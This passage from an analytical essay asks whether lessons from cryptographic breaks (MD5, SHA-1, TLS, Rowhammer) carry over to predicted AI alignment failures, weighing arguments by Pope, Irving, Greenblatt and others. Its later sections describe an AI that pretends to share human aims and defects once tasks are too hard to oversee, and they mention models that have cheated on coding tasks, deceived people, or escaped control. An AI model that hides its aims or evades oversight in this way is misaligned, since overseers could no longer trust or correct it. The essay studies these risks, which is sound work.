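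Pope also thinks intuitions from security transfer badly to machine learning. Swapping two neighboring layers of a language model does little harm, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. This shows that a model's abilities can survive careless changes, but not that its values can.

Rowhammer supports his main point, since the bit flips were only a reliability problem until Seaborn and Dullien aimed them at page tables.

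Pope accepts that users attack finished models and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But he points out that an AI that doesn't exist yet can't sabotage the people choosing how to train it. He wants them to choose methods that never create a hostile AI, since he doubts that any method could withstand one.

However, training might find the flaws without any hostile intent. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described two possible worlds in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau and others wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. In "Adversaria", training produces capable systems that exploit any gap between what developers specified and what the developers meant, so a safety method has to hold in the worst case. In "Basinland", training tends to settle into one of several regions of behavior. If developers get a system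 close to a good region, training moves it the rest of the way, so they can make some mistakes and combine partial solutions.

Irving modeled this on a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, who described five worlds that differ in which kinds of mathematical problem are hard. Cryptography is impossible in three of them. Nobody knows which of Irving's worlds we live in, just as nobody has proved which of Impagliazzo's is ours. According to a summary of the talk, the way people train and deploy AI may determine which of Irving's worlds we get. Pope's objection is sound in Basinland, but nobody can use it to dismiss a failure until he shows that we live there.

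His figure of 99 percent also describes a single use of the technique. If developers train 100 powerful AIs, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of turning out badly misaligned, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The developers would still have to catch any such AI, though without an attacker they may have a good chance of doing so.

Nora Belrose, who wrote the essay "AI is easy to control" with Pope, argued in the comments on Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that developers have a great advantage because they can adjust an AI's network directly and run many controlled experiments on it. Soares answered in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is "a huge gap" between having a network's numbers and understanding what they do. Similarly, Intel had the complete design of its processors,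 but outsiders reported Meltdown.

### A target that changes

The maxim that attacks only get better assumes that the target stays the same. MD5 was the same function in 2008 as in 1991, but AI companies keep retraining and replacing their models. Barnett and colleagues argue that cars and planes became safer through this kind of repeated revision, and that it is already working for AI. They say OpenAI's models became far better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version.

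The fact that AI systems keep changing is a good objection to applying the maxim to them, but change doesn't necessarily make them safer. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, explains that the mathematics of cryptography favors the defender, since one more bit in a key adds very little work for the defender and doubles the attacker's. He contrasts this with computer security in general, where the advantage keeps shifting between attack and defense, sometimes overnight. AI developers who rely on patches are in the same position as defenders in computer security generally.

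The history of TLS is a closer precedent for AI failures known only on paper than the history of MD5. TLS designers and programmers kept patching against Bleichenbacher's attack for 25 years, and OpenSSL's fix for Lucky Thirteen created a new padding oracle. Published defenses can fail in machine learning too. Carlini showed this in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* by breaking one from a leading security conference.

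Patching also requires someone to notice the failure while they can still fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, because methods tested on weak AIs must then work on an AI that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line between the two. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and they expect a long period in which AIs are about that powerful and people can correct mistakes. If AI improves gradually, developers would get more than one try at fixing any failure that appears during that period, but this doesn't help with failures that stay hidden until later.

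### Which predictions people remember

The cryptographic cases are famous because the attacks eventually worked, and nobody knows how many other theoretical weaknesses never led to a working attack. lc describes the same bias in the security industry. People remember warnings that came true, but within three years they forget the ones that didn't, and nobody notices the companies that ransomware never hit. An expert who lists everything that could go wrong will seem prescient when half of it happens. Security researchers also earn more when people are afraid.

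lc used Rowhammer as one example and wrote that attacks like it usually fail in practice because of small details that engineers at cloud companies have chosen carefully. Researchers have since taken over computers through DDR5 memory and graphics cards, but there are still no known victims. lc may therefore have underestimated what researchers could do, while being right about which attacks criminals would bother with.

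This bias seriously weakens the strong conclusion, that people should expect a predicted AI failure to happen. It has much less effect on the weak conclusion, that nobody should dismiss a failure merely because it hasn't been seen. A few clear counterexamples are enough to support that, even if they were hand-picked. The public record also leaves out attacks that stayed secret. Flame's collision method is known only because researchers caught the malware that used it.

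### Nothing to switch to

When MD5 began to look weak, designers could use SHA-1, and after SHA-1 they could use SHA-2. The colleague whose generator Dai broke adopted an established algorithm. Dai notes that alignment has no "standard libraries" of accepted philosophical answers. He suggests, among other things, designs that would turn out acceptably whichever philosophical position is right and, if that proves too hard, support for pausing or stopping AI development.

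Precautions therefore cost more in AI, and justifying them takes more evidence. If a precaution costs c and would prevent a failure that costs L, it is worth taking when the probability of the failure is above c / L. Suppose switching hash functions costs 1 and a forgery would cost 100. The switch is worth making if the chance of forgery is above 1 percent. If the only precaution against an AI failure that would also cost 100 is a long delay that costs 30, the probability of the failure has to be above 30 percent.

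People who fear extinction answer that the loss, L, is vastly larger for AI, which lowers the threshold again. The arithmetic is right, but it would justify almost any precaution against any disaster someone describes as bad enough. They still need a reason to think the probability isn't tiny, and that again depends on conjectures nobody can check.

Cryptographers had replacements because people had started work on them early. The write-up of Irving's talk estimates that all alignment research so far amounts to a few thousand person-years, mostly spent on a handful of approaches. It also points out that a single idea can make an apparently hopeless problem easy. Public-key cryptography began with a few ideas of that kind. So the lack of a replacement in AI is a strong reason to look for one, even if it is also a reason not to stop everything until someone finds it.

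A safer replacement might not be enough to prevent AI failures. Byrnes is pessimistic even if controlling AI has an easy technical solution, because companies and countries compete and struggle to coordinate. Cryptography had a milder problem, in that people kept using RC4 and SHA-1 for years after better algorithms were available.

### Where the comparison may understate the risk

Some differences make AI look more dangerous than a weak cipher. Schneier says that cryptographic algorithms and protocols can be defined and analyzed precisely. Cryptographers can state what makes a cipher secure, so they can recognize a break and measure the remaining security margin. Alignment has no agreed definition of this kind. Lau and his colleagues call its core concepts fuzzy and its definitions "still under construction". *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa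 and Durak, 2026) is one attempt to bring cryptography's formal methods to the subject.

A definition can help people identify what went wrong, even though it doesn't make a system safe. RSA relies on the unproved belief that nobody can factor large numbers quickly, and Krawczyk's proof for TLS left out the padding. But Krawczyk had written down his assumptions, so Möller could point to the one that failed. An AI developer with no definition of alignment may have nothing to compare a failure with.

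Another difference is that AI developers are trying to increase the same abilities that could make an AI dangerous, whereas improving a cipher doesn't make its attackers stronger. According to the write-up of Irving's talk, human intelligence also stays roughly fixed, and the tools and institutions people use to extend it improve much more slowly than AI does. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said he expects a crucial change once models pass the human level. Until then people can usually tell whether a model's work is good, but afterwards the models themselves will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Pope is more hopeful because he finds that larger models also tend to be more robust. But nobody has found an AI equivalent of lengthening a cipher's key, which adds a known amount of security for a known amount of extra computation.

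Some AI failures might also be impossible to undo, whereas a company can revoke a forged certificate or replace a stolen key. The closest equivalent in cryptography is a recorded message that someone decrypts years later, and even then the harm is limited to what the message contained. If an AI permanently escaped human control, nobody would be able to apply what they had learned from the failure.

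### Four questions about one failure

The objections suggest four questions about any failure known only on paper: whether someone has stated it precisely, whether others can check how it works, whether it takes fewer resources to cause than it used to, and whether anyone or anything would exploit it. The answers are quite different for three past weaknesses, judged by what people knew at the time.

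| | SHA-1 collision, 2005 | Flaw in MD5's compression function, 1993 | Takeover by Rowhammer, June 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise statement | Yes | Yes | Only for the bit flips |
| Checkable mechanism | Yes, on versions with fewer steps | Yes, but from starting states nobody knew how to reach | Only for the bit flips |
| Falling cost | Yes | No attack to put a cost on | Yes, as chips became denser |
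| Someone to exploit it | Forgers | Forgers, if it led to an attack | Anyone who could run a program on the machine |

An AI might behave well for as long as people can check its work, then turn against them once they can't. Models have cheated on coding tasks and deceived people, but nobody has publicly reported one that did this. Belrose and Pope argued in an essay that each generation of controllable AIs can help people control the next, and that "this process can continue indefinitely". In a comment on Byrnes's post, Ryan Greenblatt offered a counterexample in which every AI smarter than humans only pretends to share their aims, and defects when it gets tasks that are extremely hard for a human to oversee. Developers might still get useful work from each generation by monitoring it closely, but that wouldn't show that they could trust the next one.

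The AI failure has only partly been stated in precise terms. Greenblatt says what the AI would do and when, and his example clearly refutes the argument that control in one generation guarantees control in the next. But there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI shares people's aims or to tell when a task becomes too hard to oversee.

Others can check only the second part of the mechanism, that an AI that wants something its overseers would prevent does better if it waits until they can't. The first part, that training would produce an AI with such aims, is a conjecture. One argument against the conjecture is that companies train models on tasks lasting perhaps a week, which is too short for taking over the world to pay off, so models won't learn to try. Irving told 80,000 Hours that this is "a completely wrong argument", because a plan that takes years consists of much shorter pieces.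 A model that has learned to correct its own errors on week-long tasks could use the same skill on each piece. His answer explains how an AI could carry out such a plan if it acquired the goal, but not how likely it is to acquire it.

AI failures have no exact equivalent of a cryptographic attack's work factor. The closest is how much more capable AIs must become before people can't check what they do, and that gap is probably shrinking. People already take longer to verify some results, such as the 2026 attack on 7-round AES, than a model takes to produce them. But nobody can measure the gap, so nobody can plot it over time like Walker's price curve for SHA-1.

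**Would anyone exploit it?** The AI would exploit the weakness, but only if the conjecture about training is true, so the attacker and the weakness would appear together. Forgers, by contrast, wanted SHA-1 collisions whether or not Wang was right. This difference is why Pope and Yudkowsky can disagree about whether the same story describes a security problem.

The closest recorded case to this failure is the flaw that den Boer and Bosselaers found in MD5 in 1993. The flaw removed a guarantee about MD5's safety, but it could be exploited only from a pair of starting states that no one knew how to reach with a real message. Greenblatt's counterexample also removes a guarantee without providing an attack. Its starting state, also unreached, is an AI that has learned to hide its aims. MD5 was broken in 2004 by a method that began from the normal starting state.
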